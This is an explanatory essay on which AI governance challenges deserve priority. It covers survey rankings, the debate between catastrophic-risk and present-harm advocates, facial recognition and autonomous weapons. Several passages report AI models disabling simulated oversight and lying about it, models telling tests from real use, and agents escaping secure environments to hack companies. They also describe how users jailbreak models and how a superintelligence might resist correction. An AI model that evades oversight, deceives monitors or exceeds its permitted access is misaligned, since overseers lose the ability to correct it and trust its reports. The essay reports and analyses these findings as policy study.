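# Which AI governance challenges deserve priority, from surveillance and weapons to catastrophic risk?

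## How do the public and AI researchers rank the challenges?

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the effort to steer how companies and governments build and use AI. An *AI governance challenge* is a problem raised by AI that people ask governments or companies to manage. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) listed thirteen in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of American attitudes: bias in hiring software, bias in software that advises on sentencing and parole, wrong medical diagnoses, loss of data privacy, unsafe self-driving vehicles, fake and harmful content online, cyber attacks, intrusive surveillance, an arms race between the United States and China, autonomous weapons (which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action), unemployment, failures of value alignment (AI that acts against human values or its users' intentions) and "critical AI systems failure" (a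 breakdown of AI in military or infrastructure use).

Two camps disagree about which AI challenges should come first. An AI ethics camp of researchers and advocates focuses first on *present harms*, such as biased decisions, wrongful arrests and fraud, and on the power of those who cause them. An existential-risk camp of researchers, funders and advocates focuses first on catastrophe. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on a vast scale, such as the death of a tenth of humanity. *Existential risk*, the extreme case, is the risk of extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many people belong to neither camp and worry mainly about weapons, jobs or China.

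"Priority" can mean severity (how bad the harm would be), likelihood, urgency (whether waiting makes the problem harder to fix) or how much good action would do. A problem can rank high on one of these and low on another. For example, crashes of self-driving cars are likely but kill few people at a time, while an AI disaster that kills hundreds of millions may never happen. Most surveys ask how "important" or "concerning" a problem is and leave respondents to decide how to weigh the four.

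### The American public in 2018

In June 2018 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for Zhang and Dafoe. Each respondent saw five of the thirteen challenges, picked at random, and estimated how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, both in the United States and worldwide. Respondents then rated how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage each challenge carefully, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

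Respondents rated data privacy, cyber attacks, surveillance and digital manipulation (the fake-content item) as the most likely challenges. Zhang and Dafoe note that the news media were covering these four heavily at the time. A middle group, including self-driving vehicles, unemployment and value alignment, scored about seven points lower on likelihood, and criminal justice bias and critical systems failure scored another five points below that. The ranking by importance was somewhat different, with autonomous weapons third and digital manipulation in the middle of the list.

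But the ranking by importance is very weak. All thirteen means lie between 2.47 and 2.62 on a scale from 0 to 3. The standard errors are 0.02 to 0.03, so two means less than about 0.08 apart could differ by chance, and six other challenges are that close to data privacy, which ranks first. A regression on the same data in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) shows that age and programming experience predict the ratings better than the challenge does. About 85% of Americans over 73 called each issue very important, against 40% of those under 38. The share saying "very important" falls only from 64% for the top challenge to 53% for the bottom one.

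Critical systems failure ranked last, even though respondents were told that some people worry such failures "could cause 10 percent or more of all humans to die". That is more than 700 million people, yet the item scored below wrong medical diagnoses. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people marked it down because they thought it improbable, but the likelihood answers give little support for this. Four in ten respondents put the chance that the problem would affect large numbers of people worldwide at 60% or more, and a discount of a dozen points is too small to put 700 million deaths below a leak of medical records. More likely, respondents were not multiplying severity by probability, or did not take the text literally. (Zhang and Dafoe warn against taking the stated probabilities at face value for a similar question in the same survey, since people may simply have clustered around the middle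 option.) Either way, the ranking is weak evidence that Americans considered mass death unimportant.

In the similar question about global risks, respondents each judged five of fifteen. They rated "harmful consequences of AI" among the less likely and less damaging risks, next to synthetic biology and well below natural disasters and cyber attacks. Yet 12% of the same sample expected machines that outperform humans at most work to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". These answers are consistent if people expected the worst harms to come after the ten years that the risk question covered, in which case they were ranking the risks by urgency.

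### Machine learning researchers in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave much the same list to researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 people in autumn 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Men made up 91% of these respondents, about the same share as among the people who did not reply. The table gives the mean ratings from the public and the researchers.

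| Challenge | US public, 2018 | Researchers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 2.62 | 2.55 |
| Cyber attacks | 2.59 | 2.40 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.58 | 2.47 |
| Surveillance | 2.56 | 2.53 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 2.56 | 2.58 |
| Value alignment | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Hiring bias | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| Criminal justice bias | 2.53 | 2.59 |
| Digital manipulation | 2.53 | 2.47 |
| Disease diagnosis | 2.52 | 2.45 |
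| US-China competition | 2.52 | 1.77 |
| Technological unemployment | 2.50 | 2.27 |
| Critical AI systems failure | 2.47 | 2.57 |

The researchers' top five were criminal justice bias, autonomous vehicles, critical systems failure, data privacy and surveillance, again with nearly tied scores. Only US-China competition, hiring bias, unemployment and value alignment scored reliably lower than the rest. This gives little support to either the existential-risk camp, whose case centers on value alignment, or the AI ethics camp, which uses hiring bias as a standard example. Researchers ranked bias in the courts first and bias in hiring second from last, though both come from software trained on biased data. Presumably they were considering how much the victim stands to lose.

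The largest gap between the two groups concerns China, where researchers averaged 1.77 and the public 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the question's phrasing explains part of the gap, because a researcher may think the danger is real but doubt that "careful management" by companies and governments would help. Researchers who took their first degree in China averaged 2.26, compared with 1.59 for those who took theirs at European universities.

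The two groups also read different descriptions of the challenges, which makes their answers harder to compare in several rows of the table. The public read a paragraph on each challenge, while the researchers read a single line. On China, the public read about preventing an "arms race" that might end in automated escalation with nuclear weapons, and the researchers read about "reducing risks from US-China competition". On autonomous weapons, the public considered a ban, whereas the researchers considered treaties to prevent misuse.

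The critical-failure item differs most between the two surveys. The public read about a tenth of humanity dying, while the researchers' examples were a multi-day regional power outage and a trillion-dollar market crash. Researchers did rate critical systems failure as slightly more important than the public did, as Zhang and colleagues report, but the two groups were rating events that differ in severity by several orders of magnitude. The researchers' score of 2.57 shows that they took large accidents seriously. It doesn't show how they would have rated mass death, or that they feared catastrophe more than the public did.

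Researchers expressed much stronger opinions on other questions in the survey. Some 68% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority than it had, up from 49% in a 2016 survey that used a different definition. The 2019 definition was broad (more robust systems, more trustworthy, better at doing what the operator intends), so the result doesn't show that respondents would put extinction risk first. 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. Almost a third said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organization took up such weapons. Despite this opposition, managing autonomous weapons only tied for sixth in importance.

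### Extinction and everyday risks in the AI Impacts survey

The thirteen-item list did not include extinction. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked researchers about it since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues. In total, 2,778 people responded, 15% of those invited.

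About half of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The shares answering "substantial" or "extreme" were:

- 86% for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes
- 79% for the manipulation of public opinion on a large scale
- 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses
- 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations
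- 71% for worsening economic inequality

Grace and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether a high score means that a scenario is disastrous or merely probable.

Respondents estimated the probability of extinction in separate questions. The median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", depending on the wording, and the means ranged from 14% to 19%. The two sets of answers don't form a single ranking with misinformation above extinction, because a researcher can think deepfakes are nearly certain to do damage, give extinction a 5% chance, and still believe the risk of extinction matters more.

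The survey's own results give one reason to be cautious about the 5% figure. Respondents asked about extinction from "future AI advances" gave a median of 5%, while others, picked at random, gave a median of 10% for extinction from human inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern, seemingly because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

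Critics of the survey went further. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who regretted taking part, objected to "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism". He called such talk a smokescreen for more urgent problems, and others have since tested by experiment whether it distracts from them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, declined to take part because some questions told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the invitations skipped the main conferences on AI ethics. This matters a good deal for any ranking because it leaves out many of the people most likely to put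 present harms first.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that the public should know whether most AI researchers see an existential risk, and that the different concerns together give a general reason for care. She responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to the charge that the survey is biased. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so a high turnout among alarmed researchers can't explain that figure. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues add in the later journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. A larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 had a response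 rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts.

This deals fairly well with the worry about who answered, but less well with van Erven's complaint. If people who have hardly considered the matter also arrive at 5%, the number may reflect general unease more than a worked-out account of how the disaster would happen, though those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Grace allows that many respondents may have had something other than literal extinction in mind. She also discusses an experiment in which people gave answers almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events such as death by lightning, though she doubts that the effect is general. The safest conclusion is that in 2023 most of these researchers did not regard the chance of an AI catastrophe as negligible.

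About 54% of the AI researchers surveyed called the alignment problem (getting advanced AI to do what people want, not just what they literally ask for) very important or among the most important problems in the field. On the whole, though, they did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Seventy percent wanted more safety research, which the survey defined to include policy research and, for some respondents, work on bias.

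### American opinion in 2026

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. About eight in ten want the government to give high priority to protecting American workers, and the same share want high priority for keeping AI under human control (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About half want high priority for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer want it for competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

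These answers vary far more than those of 2018, probably in part because the surveys asked about different items. Zhang and Dafoe asked only about preventing harms, which hardly anyone opposes. AP-NORC's list included economic and strategic goals that some people don't share. Americans may still worry about the rivalry with China despite the low figure for that item, because someone who fears an arms race would rate preventing it high and competing in it low.

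Jobs seem to have become a higher priority since 2018, when a good standard of living for displaced workers ranked next to last. The best evidence comes from a question that the Pew Research Center has repeated word for word. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. However, a person may expect job losses without wanting the government to put them first. The same article shows that younger adults are now almost as concerned about AI as older ones. In 2024, 39% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 59% of those 65 and over. By June 2026 the figures were 55% and 59%. If importance ratings have moved in the same way, the age gap that dominated the 2018 data may have shrunk.

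Most Americans now worry about AI causing human extinction, at least when pollsters ask about it directly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

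*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American polls and shows how much such figures depend on format. When a poll offers a middle answer, many people choose it (37% in Pew's case), and the share with a positive view drops to 9%. Negative views outnumber positive ones in all five polls, though the percentages vary. Roser left out polls that rely on panels anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and got 3%. YouGov matches and weights its panel to resemble the population, but its members are also volunteers, which is one more reason not to rely on differences of a few hundredths in the 2018 ratings.

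Quinnipiac's two results are compatible. On a rating scale, a respondent can be very worried about survival, jobs and privacy all at once, so scores bunch near the top. A forced choice shows which concern people rank higher, but not by how much. If everyone scored human misuse at 3.0 and autonomous agents at 2.9, a rating scale would show a near tie, while a forced choice would show 100% picking human misuse. The result also depends on which options the pollster offers. Quinnipiac offered two ways for AI to harm humanity, and a respondent whose main fear was losing a job or being wrongly arrested had to pick one of them, volunteer that neither applied, or decline to answer.

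## Should catastrophic risk come before harms already happening?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The *Statement on AI Risk* called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It doesn't put extinction before everything else, though people often read it that way. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments should confront the threat to human existence while they also grapple with misinformation and malicious use. The existential-risk camp needs a longer argument to show that catastrophe should come first.

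### The case for catastrophe first

The argument usually has four premises:

1. AI may become able to overpower people, or to help someone kill on a massive scale.
2. The safeguards against this are unreliable.
3. The loss would be irreversible.
4. Preparation has to begin before the danger is obvious.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments initiated at a 2023 summit in Britain, is the fullest official review of the evidence. It is relevant to all four premises, though it makes no policy recommendations and doesn't rank catastrophe above other harms.

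The evidence on mass killing concerns models that already exist. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody knows how much the practical difficulties of obtaining such weapons still hold people back.

The argument that AI could overpower people is more theoretical. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe it this way in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI to do, so its goals may differ from ours. Almost any goal gives an AI reason to stay switched on and gather resources. An AI far more intelligent than people could then defeat their attempts to correct it. Such a system would have to deceive its monitors, carry out long plans and survive efforts to shut it down. Bengio and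 colleagues found early signs of these abilities in laboratories, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. They concluded, on evidence up to December 2025, that existing systems could not cause a real loss of control.

The unreliability of safeguards has the most direct support of the four premises. Users can get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up until after release. Developers can't recall a model once they publish its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior. But weak safeguards lead to catastrophe only if the model is dangerous enough.

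Loss of control is hard to reverse partly by definition, since Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The main dispute is over whether people would stop the process before then. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the idea of a doomsday computer is "don't build one", and other skeptics point out that an AI would depend on humans for chips and electricity. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could persuade, trade or manipulate its way around such obstacles. That may be right, but it assumes abilities that are themselves in dispute. Some catastrophes are also more reversible than others. Humanity could probably recover from a pandemic that killed a tenth of the population, even though the deaths would be permanent.

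The case for early preparation rests on what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too soon, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Hendrycks gives the example of COVID-19, which the public had hardly thought about before it arrived. This is a good reason to start work now, but it isn't enough to determine how much to spend.

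To put catastrophic risk first, someone who accepts all four premises must also assume that extra effort does more good there than against present harms.

### How effective altruists compare causes

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to find out where money and time do the most good. Its members compare causes by importance (the size of the problem), tractability (how much of it extra work would solve) and neglectedness (how little others are doing). 80,000 Hours, a career adviser in the movement, expresses this as a multiplication:

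good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

Neglectedness matters because of the last term. An extra $1 million increases a $100 million field's resources by 1%, but a $10 billion field's by only 0.01%.

80,000 Hours has long ranked AI at or near the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems, and in 2025 it made advanced AI its main focus. In 2022 it estimated that about 400 people (plausibly 200 to 1,000) were working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe. Many more work on it now, which weakens the argument for prioritizing it because it is neglected. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the movement (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), planned to spend about $40 million on a single round of technical AI safety grants in early 2025. But it also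 funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, because it deliberately spreads its money across several moral outlooks so that a mistake in one doesn't misdirect all its spending.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a comparison works. Policy A prevents 200,000 deaths over ten years, say by making medical software and vehicles safer. Policy B costs the same and reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity. Without B, the catastrophe has a probability *p* of happening in those ten years. B cuts that probability by a hundredth, for example from 5% to 4.95%. B therefore prevents an expected 0.01 × *p* × 800 million deaths.

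| Probability of catastrophe (*p*) | Expected deaths prevented by B | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400,000 | Twice as many |
| 2.5% | 200,000 | Equal |
| 0.5% | 40,000 | A fifth as many |

Nobody has measured *p* or the one-hundredth cut in risk. The researchers' median estimates of 5% or 10% concern extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no ten-year limit. The size of the cut matters as much as *p*, though people who argue about the probability of doom often leave it out. If B cuts the risk by only a thousandth, *p* has to reach 25% before B matches A. The effects of policy A are also uncertain, but researchers can check them against records of deaths.

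The sum also treats a certain benefit and an unlikely one as equal if they save the same expected number of lives. At the break-even point, A is certain to save 200,000 people, while B has a 1 in 4,000 chance of making any difference. Some people think only the expected number matters, and others would choose A. The sum also leaves out who bears the harm. If A's beneficiaries are mostly poor, or belong to groups that biased systems already treat worse, many people would give their claims extra weight. Because the sum counts only deaths, it also leaves out harms such as wrongful arrest.

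It also leaves out future generations, and including them can shift the result the other way. *Longtermism* gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future, so on that view preventing extinction could beat policy A even at a tiny *p*. At 5%, though, B comes out ahead even if we count only the lives of people alive today.

### Is the risk speculative, and do companies profit from it?

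In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. The letter cited a well-known critique of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In a public statement, the four objected that the letter was about imaginary "powerful digital minds" when companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data, producing large amounts of synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted regulators to require transparency and hold the companies responsible.

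Gebru and Émile Torres went further in a 2024 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. They trace the pursuit of AGI to a family of ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace these to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue, independently of this history, that nobody can properly test AGI for safety, because engineers test a product against a defined purpose and a system meant to do everything has none. The existential-risk camp could adopt this argument against building AGI unchanged.

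The ethics camp makes at least three separate claims: that catastrophic risk is speculative, that talk of it serves companies, and that this talk diverts attention from present harms.

In 2023, critics could fairly call AI takeover speculative, and less fairly biological misuse. The charge is now harder to sustain. *AISN #79*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. One target in July was Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face breach.

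None of this is loss of control as Bengio and colleagues use the term, and the step from a hacked company to mass death is still conjecture. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, also states that current capabilities are insufficient for loss of control, but it cites Bengio and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent support. Still, "speculative" describes the evidence for a risk, and a poorly evidenced risk can still be large enough to deserve some insurance. How much depends on the unmeasured numbers in the calculation above.

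The claim that talk of catastrophic risk serves companies has some force. Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "AI" has been a marketing term since a 1956 workshop, and that it lumps unrelated technologies together and affects who gets resources. A company that warns of its product's godlike power is also advertising it. Nature's editors, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. Critics in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* add that these fears reflect the outlook of wealthy parties in the global North, who overlook people suffering now in the South.

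Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, answer that industries with dangerous products usually play the danger down, as tobacco and energy companies did. They think ChatGPT explains the rush of investment better than fear of extinction does. They also note that many academics with no stake in AI companies signed the 2023 statement. The California lawsuit supports their argument, since talk of lost control has now become a legal liability for OpenAI. Even if companies do profit from the warnings, the warnings could be true. A company's interests should instead make people suspicious of the remedy it prefers, especially if that remedy is self-regulation.

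### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the diversion claim in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short text, about existential threats from AI. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and how large their impact would be. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years.

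As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. In the third, participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

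The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That fall was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Any distraction effect on individuals is therefore probably small, at least after a single sitting, though years of news coverage might have a different effect.

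The experiments share a weakness with the rating scales in the public surveys, which is that participants can raise one score without lowering another. A legislature with time for only one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to make trade-offs. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the long-term debate does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, and the data support little more than that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also treats funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

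The evidence on institutions is thinner and mixed. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. He signed a milder law on such models a year later. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, covered bias, fraud and job losses. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's research institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after extinction had become front-page news. That November, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI that centered on present harms. Support therefore didn't collapse, but we can't tell from these figures whether it would have grown faster without the talk of extinction, because interest in AI generally was rising.

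There are also signs that catastrophic risk is displacing present harms. At the 2023 British summit, three of the four roundtables on risk were about catastrophic risks. The International AI Safety Report, which came out of the summit, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage in its 2025 edition. The 2026 edition drops these topics to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI, though it keeps fraud, fake intimate images and jobs. Bengio and colleagues explain that a United Nations panel and others cover the broader concerns. Little is lost if the panel does that well, but if it doesn't, dropping these topics will be a clear case of the displacement the ethics camp feared, and surveys of individuals would not have detected it.

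Some people who fear extinction have decided that talking about it doesn't work. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most likely to mobilize people. They recommend campaigning on those two themes to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. Because existential risk moves so few people, discussing it is unlikely to distract the public much from present harms, though it may still distract officials.

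### Attempts to bring the camps together

Several scholars have argued that the choice between the camps is partly false. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2019 that near-term and long-term work overlap, since better ways to explain and verify today's systems should help with later ones, and the rules governments set now will shape what they can do later. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected in 2020 that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they are. If a chatbot might help someone start a pandemic next year, the harm would be soon, uncertain and extreme, so neither label fits. Separating the questions clears up much of the confusion but doesn't settle which risks should come first, because people can agree on all four answers and still weigh certainty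 against extremity differently.

Some researchers argue that present harms could contribute to a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can make other existential risks worse through its social and political effects, without any AI takeover. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which manipulation, surveillance, lost trust and economic damage weaken society until a shock causes it to collapse. If this is right, working on present harms is also a way of working on existential risk. But neither work estimates how likely such a collapse is, and without an estimate, almost any harm could be described as existentially important. Present harms such as wrongful arrests also matter even if they don't make collapse more likely.

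Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that the camps seek what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which they support the same policy without having to agree on why. A law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents to an independent investigator would suit this approach well. The ethics camp would learn about wrongful arrests and denied benefits, and the existential-risk camp would learn about AI agents that break out of test environments. Both would get outside scrutiny of companies that prefer to keep such incidents private.

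Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, divide the debate by whether people take AI's power to transform society seriously and whether they take seriously the human and organizational bottlenecks that slow its effects. Two of the three had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species. In the 2026 article, all three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they say many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics often ignore the bottlenecks. They write that others defend existing institutions so firmly that they block improvements, such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want a broad set of defenses and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the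 most neglected.

Stronger hospitals and better-protected computer networks would help against a scam, a cyber attack or an engineered virus. They might also help against a superintelligence, but that depends on whether the bottlenecks would hold, a factual question on which Kapoor and colleagues disagree with the people most worried about takeover. The article also announces the launch of their new research organization, and its 2x2 chart does not show how a funder should split a budget.

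None of these proposals resolves every conflict. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning training data of bias and abuse, which can reduce present harms but may do nothing about an AI that pursues the wrong goals. The camps compete for money and staff in such cases. They can also want opposite things when a developer considers publishing a model's weights. People who worry about concentrated corporate power often favor publication, because it lets universities, small firms and poorer countries study and adapt a model without a large company's permission. Those who worry about catastrophe object that anyone can remove a published model's safeguards and nobody can take the model back. A government deciding whether to allow the release of a very capable model cannot satisfy both groups.

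## What is the case for putting surveillance, weapons or jobs first?

Campaigners on surveillance, autonomous weapons and jobs argue, as the existential-risk camp does, that the damage will become much harder to undo if governments wait. Unlike that camp, they can point to people who have already been harmed. Their opponents mostly accept that some harm is real, but dispute how large it is or whether new rules would reduce it.

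### Surveillance

The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the digital civil liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation want governments to ban police from using facial recognition, at least for mass surveillance. They argue that the software leads police to innocent people and scares others away from protests. They also doubt that cities will give up these systems after paying for them, so they want to block them before they are installed.

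In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had matched his old driver's license photo to a blurry image of a man stealing watches. Police then showed his photo to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and the contractor picked him out. The ACLU sued for him, and in 2024 Detroit paid $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone. By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States. The true number is probably higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software.

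Some groups face these errors far more than others. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory. When comparing photos of two different people, many algorithms wrongly declared a match 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. In searches of a large database, which is how police look for a suspect, Black women had the most false matches. But some of the most accurate algorithms showed hardly any gap between groups, so the bias is not inevitable.

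Police don't always use the best algorithm or the best setting. In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory published its tests of the software used to search the national police database. At one setting, when the person in the photo was not in the database, the software returned a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had made the setting stricter to reduce this bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

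Better accuracy would have spared Williams, but it does not prevent mass tracking. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the street in the year to September 2025. The operations led to 962 arrests and produced only ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. That error rate is excellent, but police still scanned over 3,000 faces for every arrest. An error-free system would be even better than today's systems at listing everyone who attended a rally or visited a clinic.

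American immigration agents began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify in 2025 to identify people by pointing a camera at them. According to an internal document obtained by the news site 404 Media, people can't refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, even those of citizens. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. 404 Media reported that the app gave two wrong names for the same detained woman.

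The evidence that surveillance frightens protesters away is weaker than the evidence of misidentification. In 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. That June, a record crowd of well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest anyway. The law may have deterred people with more to lose, such as teachers or migrants, and we can't tell from a crowd count who stayed home. The case does support the campaigners' point about reversibility, because a government with new aims could turn a crime-fighting tool on a peaceful march by changing one law.

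Police reply that facial recognition finds dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss, and that human eyewitnesses make mistakes too. Both are true, and Detroit's settlement shows that a city can add safeguards later. But police may not follow them. New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 and allowed limited use in 2022, and in 2025 The Washington Post revealed that police had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, apparently in breach of the limits. A rule requiring other evidence before an arrest would have prevented most of the known wrongful arrests, if police had followed it. Even an accurate system would leave open whether people should be able to walk through a city without the state knowing who they are, which is a question of values.

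### Autonomous weapons

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) calls for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over force. A machine that attacks whatever fits a target profile may not recognize that a soldier is trying to surrender. If it kills the wrong person, holding anyone responsible may be impossible, because the commander did not foresee the attack and the programmer did not choose the target. The machine learning researchers who said in 2019 that they would resign over work on such weapons presumably had similar worries.

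The argument for acting now on autonomous weapons is that it is easier to agree to forgo a weapon before armies have bought thousands and built their plans around them. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread.

In *Future generations must be protected* (2024), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for binding limits on all others. Under such rules, a ship could probably keep a system that shoots down incoming missiles.

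The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly urged states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Delegates repeated the appeal at an event covered in *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva that November but failed to launch treaty negotiations. They agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and extended the talks to 2028. The text leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and the consensus rule lets any one state block it.

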